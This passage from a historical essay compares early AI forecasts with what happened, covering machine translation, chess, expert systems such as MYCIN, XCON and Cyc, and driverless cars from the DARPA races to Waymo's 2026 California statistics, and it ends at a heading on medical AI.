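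The committee also cited tests in which readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations and took 21% longer. After editing, comprehension was still 13% lower. The report's samples include two versions of the problem with the pen. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pig", which literally means "little sea pig", as "the maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".

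Victor Yngve, who led the MIT translation project, told the committee that fully automatic translation would arrive some day, but that it needed "considerable basic knowledge" nobody yet had. He wrote that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it.

The committee recommended paying for linguistics as a science and for practical aids to human translators. The following year, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects. Substantial US funding did not return for about twenty years.

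Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the committee was right about the poor quality of machine translation but argues that it judged too narrowly. The committee considered only what the US government needed, mainly translations from Russian, and found no shortage of translators. It ignored companies that sold abroad and countries with several official languages. It also printed the 1954 sentences beside the output of newer systems and remarked that the old ones were more readable, although linguists had built the 1954 system for those sentences and the newer systems were translating unprepared text. The research probably cost closer to $12–13 million than the often-quoted $20 million.

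The criticism of the committee's view of demand is strong, because people soon found uses for imperfect translation. The US Air Force adopted a rule-based system called SYSTRAN in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. If weather bulletins count as one of Dostert's important areas, his forecast has a delay ratio of 23 ÷ 5, or 4.6. A more generous judge could count the Georgetown system that a European nuclear laboratory in Italy installed in 1963, which gives a ratio of 1.8, but essentially the same system produced the "maritime piglets" mistranslation.

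### Learning from translated text

General machine translation became useful through a method that learns from translated text instead of relying on rules written by linguists. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM obtained the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both English and French, and extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) described how a computer could learn to translate from these pairs.

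To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that makes this product as large as possible:

P(E) × P(F | E)

The first term is the probability that someone would write E in English. This is higher for good English, and the program estimates it by counting which words tend to follow which. The second term is the probability that a translator given E would produce F, which is higher when E has the same meaning as F.

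Estimating the second term requires matching each English word with its French translation, and the parliamentary record does not mark these matches. The program starts by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It uses these probabilities to calculate which words probably match in each pair of sentences, uses the matches to improve the probabilities, and repeats. This procedure gave "bravo" as the most likely French translation of "hear", with a probability of 0.992, because English speakers in that parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French speakers shout "Bravo!"

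The first results were poor. The group limited the program to the 1,000 most common English words and gave it 73 new French sentences. The program translated 48% of them acceptably, and 37% of its output was ungrammatical. But the group had trained the translation part on only about 1% of their data, so they had an obvious way to improve it.

Google released a statistical translator to the public in April 2006. Och (2006) explained in *Statistical machine translation live* that most commercial systems at the time still relied on rules that linguists had written, whereas Google's learned from billions of words of text. An early version took 1,000 machines 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences, and the engineers had to make it thousands of times faster before its release.

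Researchers then replaced the tables of probabilities with neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights until they predict the words human translators chose. In 2014 researchers introduced networks that processed a whole sentence before translating it, and soon afterwards a method called attention, which lets the network use every word of the original as it chooses each word of the translation. Google adopted neural networks for its translator in 2016. Weaver's idea of using more of the surrounding words eventually worked, once a network had learned enough about boxes and pens from other text.

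Brown and colleagues blamed the long delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. But machine translation also needed new ideas, even though Weaver had proposed statistical methods five years before Dostert's forecast. Statisticians worked out the procedure for learning from unmatched words only in the 1970s, and attention came forty years after that. The Georgetown team could not have achieved what Dostert forecast by writing more rules, however much money it had. His forecast therefore belongs with Homi Bhabha's fusion forecast, among the claims that needed a missing idea, rather than with cases of late engineering. If Google's 2006 release counts as delivery, the delay ratio is 52 ÷ 5, or about 10.

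Machine translation is now very good. PPC Land's *Google Translate turns 20* reports that more than a billion people use Google's service each month to translate about a trillion words. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of the field's main annual contest, in which professional annotators compared machine and human translations of deliberately difficult texts. The human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs, though the best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender. *REBEAL* (2026), a paper on scoring translations, argues that human reference translations are no longer the best available.

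### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI, called the mistake of 1954 the *first-step fallacy*, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they assume that an early success is the start of a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

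The logic is sound, because people usually solve the easiest part of a problem first, so solving it is weak evidence of how hard the rest will be. But some first steps do lead to the goal. Dostert described his demonstration as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers flew for twelve seconds in 1903. Sixteen years later, two airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Useful reactors also followed Enrico Fermi's first chain reaction.

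Machine translation is a good test because the field started twice, with the Georgetown system in 1954 and a different system in 1990. The 1990 system led to a working product, although anyone comparing the output would have bet on the 1954 system, which printed fluent sentences while the 1990 system failed more than half the time. Its builders had tested the 1990 system on sentences they had not used to build it, and they could expect it to improve with more text and faster computers, both of which were getting cheaper every year. The Georgetown system could improve only if linguists wrote more rules, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones.

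Bar-Hillel had suggested a similar test in 1960. One of the Georgetown groups was claiming high-quality, fully automatic translation of chemistry papers. He pointed out that the group had demonstrated its system mostly on text it had already analysed, and that the output was much worse when the group was given a text it had only partly prepared. He wanted an outsider to choose the texts. These are only two cases, but they suggest checking who chose the examples before judging the results.

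### Chess: late, with little new theory

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Journals printed the forecast in 1958, and critics quoted it for decades as an example of AI hype. Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day in a 1965 paper, and two years later an MIT program beat him.

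In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue never held the official title, but beating the champion in a match is close enough to what Simon and Newell meant. Their forecast took almost forty years to come true instead of ten, so its delay ratio is about 4.

Deep Blue's basic method was older than the forecast. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, scoring each resulting position, and choosing the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. The difficulty is the number of positions. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 1.8 billion positions (35⁶).

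A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers worked out in the 1950s, cuts this number drastically, in the best case from 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. If the computer finds one reply that makes a move worse than another move it has already examined, it can drop the move without checking the other replies. Over the next forty years, programmers kept the method Shannon had described and greatly improved it with many refinements, such as remembering positions the program had already scored and searching further when a position was unsettled.

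The rest was speed. A program that IBM researchers wrote in 1957 examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about six a second. Deep Blue, with hundreds of purpose-built chips, examined about 200 million a second, over 30 million times as many. That is an average speedup of about 75 times per decade over forty years. A computer 75 times faster than the 1957 one would not have come close to beating a world champion.

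Simon and Newell were therefore right that no major idea was missing, though not quite for the reasons they had in mind. They expected chess programs to play as people do, by considering only a few promising moves, but years of work on that approach produced weaker players than plain fast search did. The same forecast would have been wrong for the board game Go, where a player has about 250 possible moves and nobody could write a reliable formula for scoring a position. Go programs remained at amateur level until researchers found a new search method in 2006 and combined it with neural networks, which led to DeepMind's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 1957 an expert could easily have thought chess and Go posed the same problem.

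### MYCIN's blinded test

In the 1970s researchers around Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford University came to believe that programs needed knowledge more than cleverer reasoning. They built *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues designed to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, does not hold a standard stain and grows without oxygen, it is probably *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6). Doctors answered a series of questions, and MYCIN combined the certainties from all the rules that applied and recommended drugs and doses.

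In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published an unusually careful test of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They collected ten recommended treatments for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the other eight came from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a doctor training in infectious diseases, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight experts from other institutions then rated every treatment without knowing who had recommended it or that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber could receive up to 80 ratings of "acceptable".

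| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best of the five specialists | 50 | 62.5% |
| Doctor training in infectious diseases | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

The study used only ten cases, so the gap between MYCIN and the best specialists could easily be due to chance, but the program clearly performed at their level. Experts rejected more than a third of even the best prescriber's treatments because they disagreed with one another about what was acceptable. Comparing MYCIN with a single expert would have measured that expert's habits as much as the program's skill.

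No hospital used MYCIN for routine care. It ran on a large shared computer at Stanford and had no connection to patients' records, so a doctor had to spend about half an hour typing in information for each consultation. Nobody had settled who would be liable for a bad recommendation, and someone would have had to update the rules as new drugs appeared and bacteria became resistant. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor had to suspect one of them before it could help. Its builders had matched a specialist's judgement, which had looked like the hardest problem, but had barely begun on integration. Developers of medical AI met the same obstacles forty years later.

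### XCON's savings and its upkeep

An expert system with a more routine task was far more successful. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers specified from a catalogue of thousands of parts. Salespeople often left out a cable or ordered components that did not fit together. To catch these errors, DEC had technicians check every order and assembled many systems in its own plants before shipping them. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, later called XCON, that checked an order, added whatever was missing and worked out where each part should go. DEC started using it in 1980.

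By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders and was getting 95–98% of them right. DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year by assembling machines faster and giving away fewer parts to make up for mistakes. XCON had advantages that MYCIN lacked, since DEC owned the program, employed its users and already kept its parts list on a computer. An error usually wasted a technician's afternoon, and the technician could report it so that someone could correct the rule. DEC could therefore make money from a program that was right 95% of the time, but a doctor could hardly accept one dangerous prescription in twenty.

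Maintenance was much harder than DEC had expected. The program had fewer than 1,000 rules when it went into service and about 6,200 by 1987, and the engineers had to change about half of them every year as DEC brought out new products. At the 1987 size, that is about twelve changes every working day. Since any rule could affect when others applied, a small change could break a distant part of the program, and DEC eventually had to develop a stricter way of organising the rules. A forecaster who counted only the cost of building the first version would have missed most of the expense.

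### Cyc and the universal encyclopedia

Expert systems could use only the knowledge written into their rules. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the hypothetical example of using MYCIN for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, McCarthy wrote, but by then the patient would be dead, because the program had no rules for treating the diarrhoea that makes cholera deadly.

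The computer scientist Douglas Lenat concluded that programs needed common sense, and that people would have to type it in. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started the Cyc project, which in effect set out to write the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Lenat was mainly interested in the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people who die stay dead or that a glass of water has to stay upright. His staff wrote these facts in a logical notation so a program could draw conclusions from them. This was also meant to answer Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs, since the computer would store one fact and infer the rest.

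Lenat's case for Cyc was one of the purest claims that only engineering remained. He thought the main obstacle was the amount of knowledge Cyc needed, and that a large enough team could enter it. A 1986 estimate put the work at 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The plan was for Cyc to know enough by the mid-1990s to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest by itself.

By the early 2020s Cyc's staff had spent about 2,000 person-years on the project, nearly six times the estimate, and had entered some 30 million rules and facts. Cyc's company sold it for narrower jobs, such as helping a hospital search its patient records, but Cyc never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. The delay ratio for that milestone is at least 4 and still growing. Cyc is also unusually strong evidence of a missing idea, because it got several times the planned labour and still did not produce the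 result. Machines later acquired broad everyday knowledge through neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing the rules. This weakens the possible defence that the estimate was too low and that 300 million rules would have been enough.

Lenat continued to defend Cyc. In a 2023 paper published shortly before his death, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that language models still reasoned unreliably, and that a system like Cyc could supply them with explicit knowledge and check their conclusions step by step.

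## 2004 to 2026: driverless cars

XCON paid for itself even though it got up to one order in twenty wrong, because technicians could correct its mistakes. A driverless car that made dangerous mistakes at anything like that rate would be useless, and its builders cannot control what it will encounter on the road. Driverless cars are also a well-documented test of the claim that only engineering remains, because executives promised them by specific years and California requires operators to report what their cars do.

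### Three races and a perfect ride

Demonstrations of self-driving began long before 2004. Karpathy told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. In 1995, two of the university's researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles while they worked the pedals.

Five years later, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. To speed this up, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. Fifteen vehicles started in March 2004. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, went a little over seven miles before getting stuck on an embankment.

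In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. Its laser scanners could find flat ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast, so its software recorded how that ground looked in the camera image and searched the rest of the image for similar ground. The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic law among other robots and some 50 human drivers. Six of eleven finished the 60-mile course. DARPA had left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

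Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and began its own project in January 2009. The company's founders asked the team to complete ten 100-mile routes on Californian roads without a person taking over, which it did in less than two years. Around 2014, a friend on the project took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. Karpathy recalls the drive as perfect, and thought the product was very close. Google renamed the project Waymo in 2016, and it started carrying the public in Palo Alto in 2025.

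### The promised dates

The table compares seven dated promises with what happened, taking the end of the year named as each deadline. Where nobody has yet delivered what was promised, the ratio uses December 2026 as the end date, so it is a minimum.

| Forecaster and date | Promise | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, January 2008 | Driverless cars on the road | About 2018 | Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 | 1.2 |
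| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use one within five years | 2017 | The same opening | 1.5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford closed its driverless unit in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Not delivered | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for night rides in part of San Francisco from June 2022, and closed in 2024 | 2.2 to the first paid ride |
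| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to a million trips a day in 20,000 Jaguars | About 2022 | Perhaps 130,000 a day in September 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025 | At least 4.5 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, even though General Motors made it before Google started working on driverless cars. This is partly because a three-year delay adds only 30% to a ten-year forecast but 150% to a two-year one. But the later forecasts also missed by more years. By 2016 the executives had seen excellent demonstrations, and they were competing for investors and engineers with rivals who were also naming early dates.

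### Tempe, Phoenix and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

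The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added the delay because the car kept braking hard for things that weren't there. The person hired to monitor the road was watching a video. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In 2020 it transferred its driverless unit to a smaller company and invested $400 million in that company.

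Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, and opened the service to the public in October 2020. By the definitions used here, this was the first deployment, because anyone could order a car and choose where it took them. Waymo still chose the area, however, and it had picked one with wide, sunny streets.

Cruise went straight to San Francisco, arguing that a car able to handle a difficult city could handle an easy one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then pulled over, as its software prescribed after a minor collision, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later,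 accusing the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

When California suspended Cruise's robotaxis, Waymo kept running in San Francisco, and in June 2024 it let anyone in the city order a ride. But many people treated Cruise's failure as the whole industry's. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, although the suspension applied only to Cruise.

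### How many miles prove a car safe

Road deaths are so rare per mile that an executive could not have proved a driverless car safe by 2020 without selling it first, however well it drove. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety.

Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its builders can be 95% confident that its true rate is below F once that probability has fallen to 5%:

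(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F). The numerator is about −3.0 and, because F is tiny, the denominator is almost exactly −F, so the fleet needs about 3 ÷ F miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the rate RAND used for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

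That only shows that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. RAND estimates that showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better fleet about 44, but chance alone can shift a count of 44 by six or seven either way, so a shorter test could not reliably tell the two apart. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone.

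The RAND researchers' calculation needed no new mathematics, so the people who promised robotaxis by 2020 could have done it themselves. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the researchers mention neither of two papers that had made the same kind of argument about aerospace nearly a quarter of a century earlier.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. But the simple formula applies only if there have been no deaths, and by the end of 2025 at least two people had died in crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo. If those deaths count, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. The formula also requires that the car stay the same, but Waymo updates its software constantly.

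Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. On the roads where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is only 14 million miles. Waymo's cars had three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the company calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same miles.

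The company made that assessment itself, using a method it has published in journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did an independent check. According to Carrier Management (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars and kept the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

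The advantage was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, a difference that Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may only reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo's own analysis leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. Even so, a gap this wide in two separate analyses is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver in the places where they run.

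### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". By his rule of thumb, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. He was describing tasks where failure has severe consequences, and he includes serious software as well as driving. He told Patel that demonstrations now leave him "extremely unimpressed", especially those prepared specially to be shown.

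Human crash rates give a rough idea of how much more reliable driverless cars must become. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, a human driver has a crash that would be reported to police on one ten-mile trip in every 25,000, which is more than four nines of reliability. For deaths, the figure is one trip in about 9 million, or nearly seven nines. A car that completes 90% of its trips without help therefore needs between three and four more nines to match people on ordinary crashes alone. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, two or three nines in five years, that would take roughly six to nine years.

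Counting from his ride in 2014, this gives a date between 2020 and 2023, which is close to what happened. The match is partly luck, because the pace comes from one company and the service from another, and most of the time when a test driver takes over, the car would not have crashed without the takeover.

It isn't obvious why each nine should cost the same, since the situations that cause the remaining failures become about ten times rarer each time. Engineers who want ten examples of something that happens once in 100,000 miles need a million miles of driving, and 10 million for something ten times rarer. The cost per nine can stay level only if collecting experience keeps getting cheaper, as it did in driving. Waymo's cars had covered 10 million miles on public roads by late 2018, and the company had simulated about a thousand times as many by the following summer. Once passengers started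 paying, the miles that produced data also brought in money.

### What the work consisted of

Much of the difficulty came from the long tail of rare situations. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, showed one of its cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom in the road. No engineer would write a rule for that, so the car has to slow down when it encounters something unfamiliar and wait until the way is clear.

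Waiting can be the wrong response, though. Brooks, a roboticist, was receiving a delivery on his steep street in San Francisco in November 2025 when an empty Waymo came down and tried to squeeze past the load sticking out of the back of the truck. He stood in front of the car to push it back, but it tried twice more. He writes that any human driver would have understood what was going on and turned round. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses in Austin that had stopped to let children on or off.

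Waymo's cars also depend on detailed maps of every lane, kerb and traffic light. The car compares its sensor data with the map, so it can locate itself to within a few centimetres and focus on whatever moves. Waymo therefore has to survey each new city first. When Waymo announced its first German city in August 2026, Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that the company would start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

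The laser scanner on the roof of most cars that finished the 2007 race cost about $75,000. Waymo started making its own, and said in 2017 that it had cut the price by 90%. Its previous generation of cars carried 29 cameras and five laser scanners, while its new vans need 13 cameras and four laser scanners. About 300 of these vans were carrying passengers in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

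People still help the cars. When a Waymo can't determine what to do, it sends a request to someone in an operations centre, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving. Karpathy said "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds the cleaners, the people who plug the cars in, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

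This arrangement failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The cars came to more than 7,000 dead lights that day, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step during its early deployment, and that the step had worked well in smaller power cuts. Each car behaved as designed. The system failed because perhaps a thousand of them were in the same city, so testing with a few cars would not have revealed the problem.

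Operators also have to pay for their fleets. In October 2025, Karpathy doubted that Waymo was making money, given the cost of the cars, their upkeep and years of development. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand, and Brooks puts its revenue at about $350 million a year. Every operator also needs permission to run its cars. In California, one agency decides whether a car may drive without a human driver and another decides whether it may charge for the ride, and they approve new areas separately. Waymo has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars.

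### The services in late 2026

Waymo carried passengers in three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025, five at the end of that year and 13 by September 2026, though Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities. Waymo does not disclose its fleet size, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. Waymo opens new cities gradually. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it first accepted riders from a waiting list, then announced in October in *From the road* (2026) that anyone there could order a car. Two weeks later, it expanded its territory in five areas by nearly 250 square miles.

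California's figures are the most detailed. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) goes through the latest release. The second-quarter totals below are back-calculated from that release.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
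| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Stops for remote assistance, per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions, counting any contact | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | About 10 | 6.0 |

September was a record month, with 1,528,823 rides, about 50% more than a year earlier. July and August had been weak. Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways for more than two months and brought them back gradually from the end of July, which Hubbard thinks explains the dip.

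The growth in empty miles matters more for the business, because a taxi that drives almost half its miles empty has to cover its costs with fares from the other half. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for the growth, including a fleet that has outgrown demand and the use of cars to prepare for new territory.

The cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, though some happened with nobody on board. Waymo therefore has fewer than two nines of reliability when measured by trips completed without help, but nearly five when measured by crashes. The two figures differ because the cars can usually tell when they are stuck and people are ready to help them. Waymo could therefore open to the public long before its cars could handle everything by themselves, as long as they failed by stopping. But the rate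 of these stops did not fall between the two quarters, so Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles.

Tesla is trying to do without laser scanners and detailed maps, which would make its cars cheaper and let them drive anywhere. Its Austin service began with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of 2025, then a month later promised to double the fleet, to about 60. In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides without the employee. The service has since spread to other cities, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Tesla's Houston zone is about as big as the territory Waymo added that week. A large zone can still have very few cars. Karpathy expects Tesla's approach to spread further in the end, but he used to run it and may be biased.

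In China, Baidu's Apollo Go has carried paying passengers without a driver since August 2022, first in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. By the end of October 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo at the time. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. So at least two companies, Waymo and Baidu, went from demonstration to deployment within two years of each other, using different cars under different governments.

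Robotaxis are still a long way from transformative deployment. Waymo's cars account for roughly 0.04% of the miles driven in California, its biggest market. Karpathy says he will call self-driving finished when people no longer need a driving licence, and that by this standard the end "is not near yet".

### A sceptic's dated forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a former director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel. Most give a date before which something will not happen. He has scored them in public every New Year's Day since, and plans to continue until 2050. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that when he published the list, people expected truck-driving jobs to disappear soon.

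| Driverless taxi service | Brooks's earliest date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| In ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | 13 or 14 in September 2026 |
| To and from any address in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, by 2024 |

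Brooks predicted the spread of driverless services well but misjudged what the cars would be able to do. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he predicted for 2032 and that it arrived eight years early. But he does not count this as a simple failed prediction, because people help the cars remotely, which is not what the companies had promised. He wrote in January that the cars were believed to need this help every few miles, but California's figures now show much longer distances between interventions.

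In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion started by calvinfo, one reader accuses Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" to make his predictions come out right. The reader points out that Waymo's test cars went about 10,000 miles between disengagements in 2024. That figure doesn't refute Brooks, because it measures how often test drivers took over, not how often driverless cars requested advice. The better objection is that the engineering standard defining the levels of automation distinguishes remote advice from remote driving, and a car that receives advice can still count as driverless.

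His predictions also have a built-in advantage. "Not before 2035" holds every year until the event happens, and remains right if it never does, while an executive who promises a car by 2020 is right only if it arrives by then.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have fallen due, and he counts none as having come true, either on time or since. The missed deadlines are damning, even if a sceptic collecting examples will tend to pick bold ones. His finding that none has come true since depends on a strict definition that excludes cars with remote help. If remote help is allowed, several of the predictions describe a ride that a person in Phoenix or San Francisco can now order by phone, usually from a different company than the one whose executive made the prediction.

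### Late engineering or missing ideas?

The record supports two accounts of what went wrong. One is that the executives were right that driverless cars could be built with known methods and wrong only about how long it would take. The other is that engineers changed their methods so much along the way that the cars of 2026 depend on ideas nobody had when the promises began.

The best candidate for a missing idea is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A few weeks after Brin made his five-year promise in September 2012, a network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field changed course. Google's engineers soon applied similar networks to spotting pedestrians. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's head of engineering, said in 2018 that within months they had cut the error rate a hundredfold, which adds two nines of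 reliability. Before that, the cars relied much more on hand-written features and rules, and it is hard to see how refining those would have produced the same improvement.

Still, the older methods might have worked eventually. Google had used them to drive its ten routes, and laser scanners measure the distance to a pedestrian directly, without having to recognise one. Neural networks weren't new to driving either, since Carnegie Mellon had steered a van with a small one in 1989. The 2012 advance came mostly from combining more examples, faster chips and better ways of training. By the test used for the earlier cases, a discovery that people can name and date did follow Brin's promise, but nobody can show that the cars would have failed without it.

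That defence of the second account does not work for the promises made from 2016 onwards, which missed by the widest margin. By then every serious team was using deep learning. The most important later idea was the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017. Waymo now uses transformers to predict what other people on the road will do, but it already had cars with empty driver's seats on public roads in November 2017, too soon for transformers to have made the difference. Its work between then and 2026 consisted of finding rare situations, making sensors cheaper, mapping cities, hiring staff and obtaining permits.

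For Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Waymo, the evidence favours the view that only engineering remained, but that it took longer than predicted. Uber and General Motors each gave up after an accident and heavy spending, with no sign that they had reached the limit of what the methods could do. Tesla's case is still open. Musk has insisted since 2016 that a car can drive itself without laser scanners. Tesla's cars at first used radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but in 2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. It has also replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a single large network trained on its customers' driving. If its cars come to match Waymo's safety record without laser scanners, Musk will have been right about what was needed but wrong by many years about the date. If they can't, his promise may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

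## 2011 to 2026: medical AI that tested well and was slow to enter use

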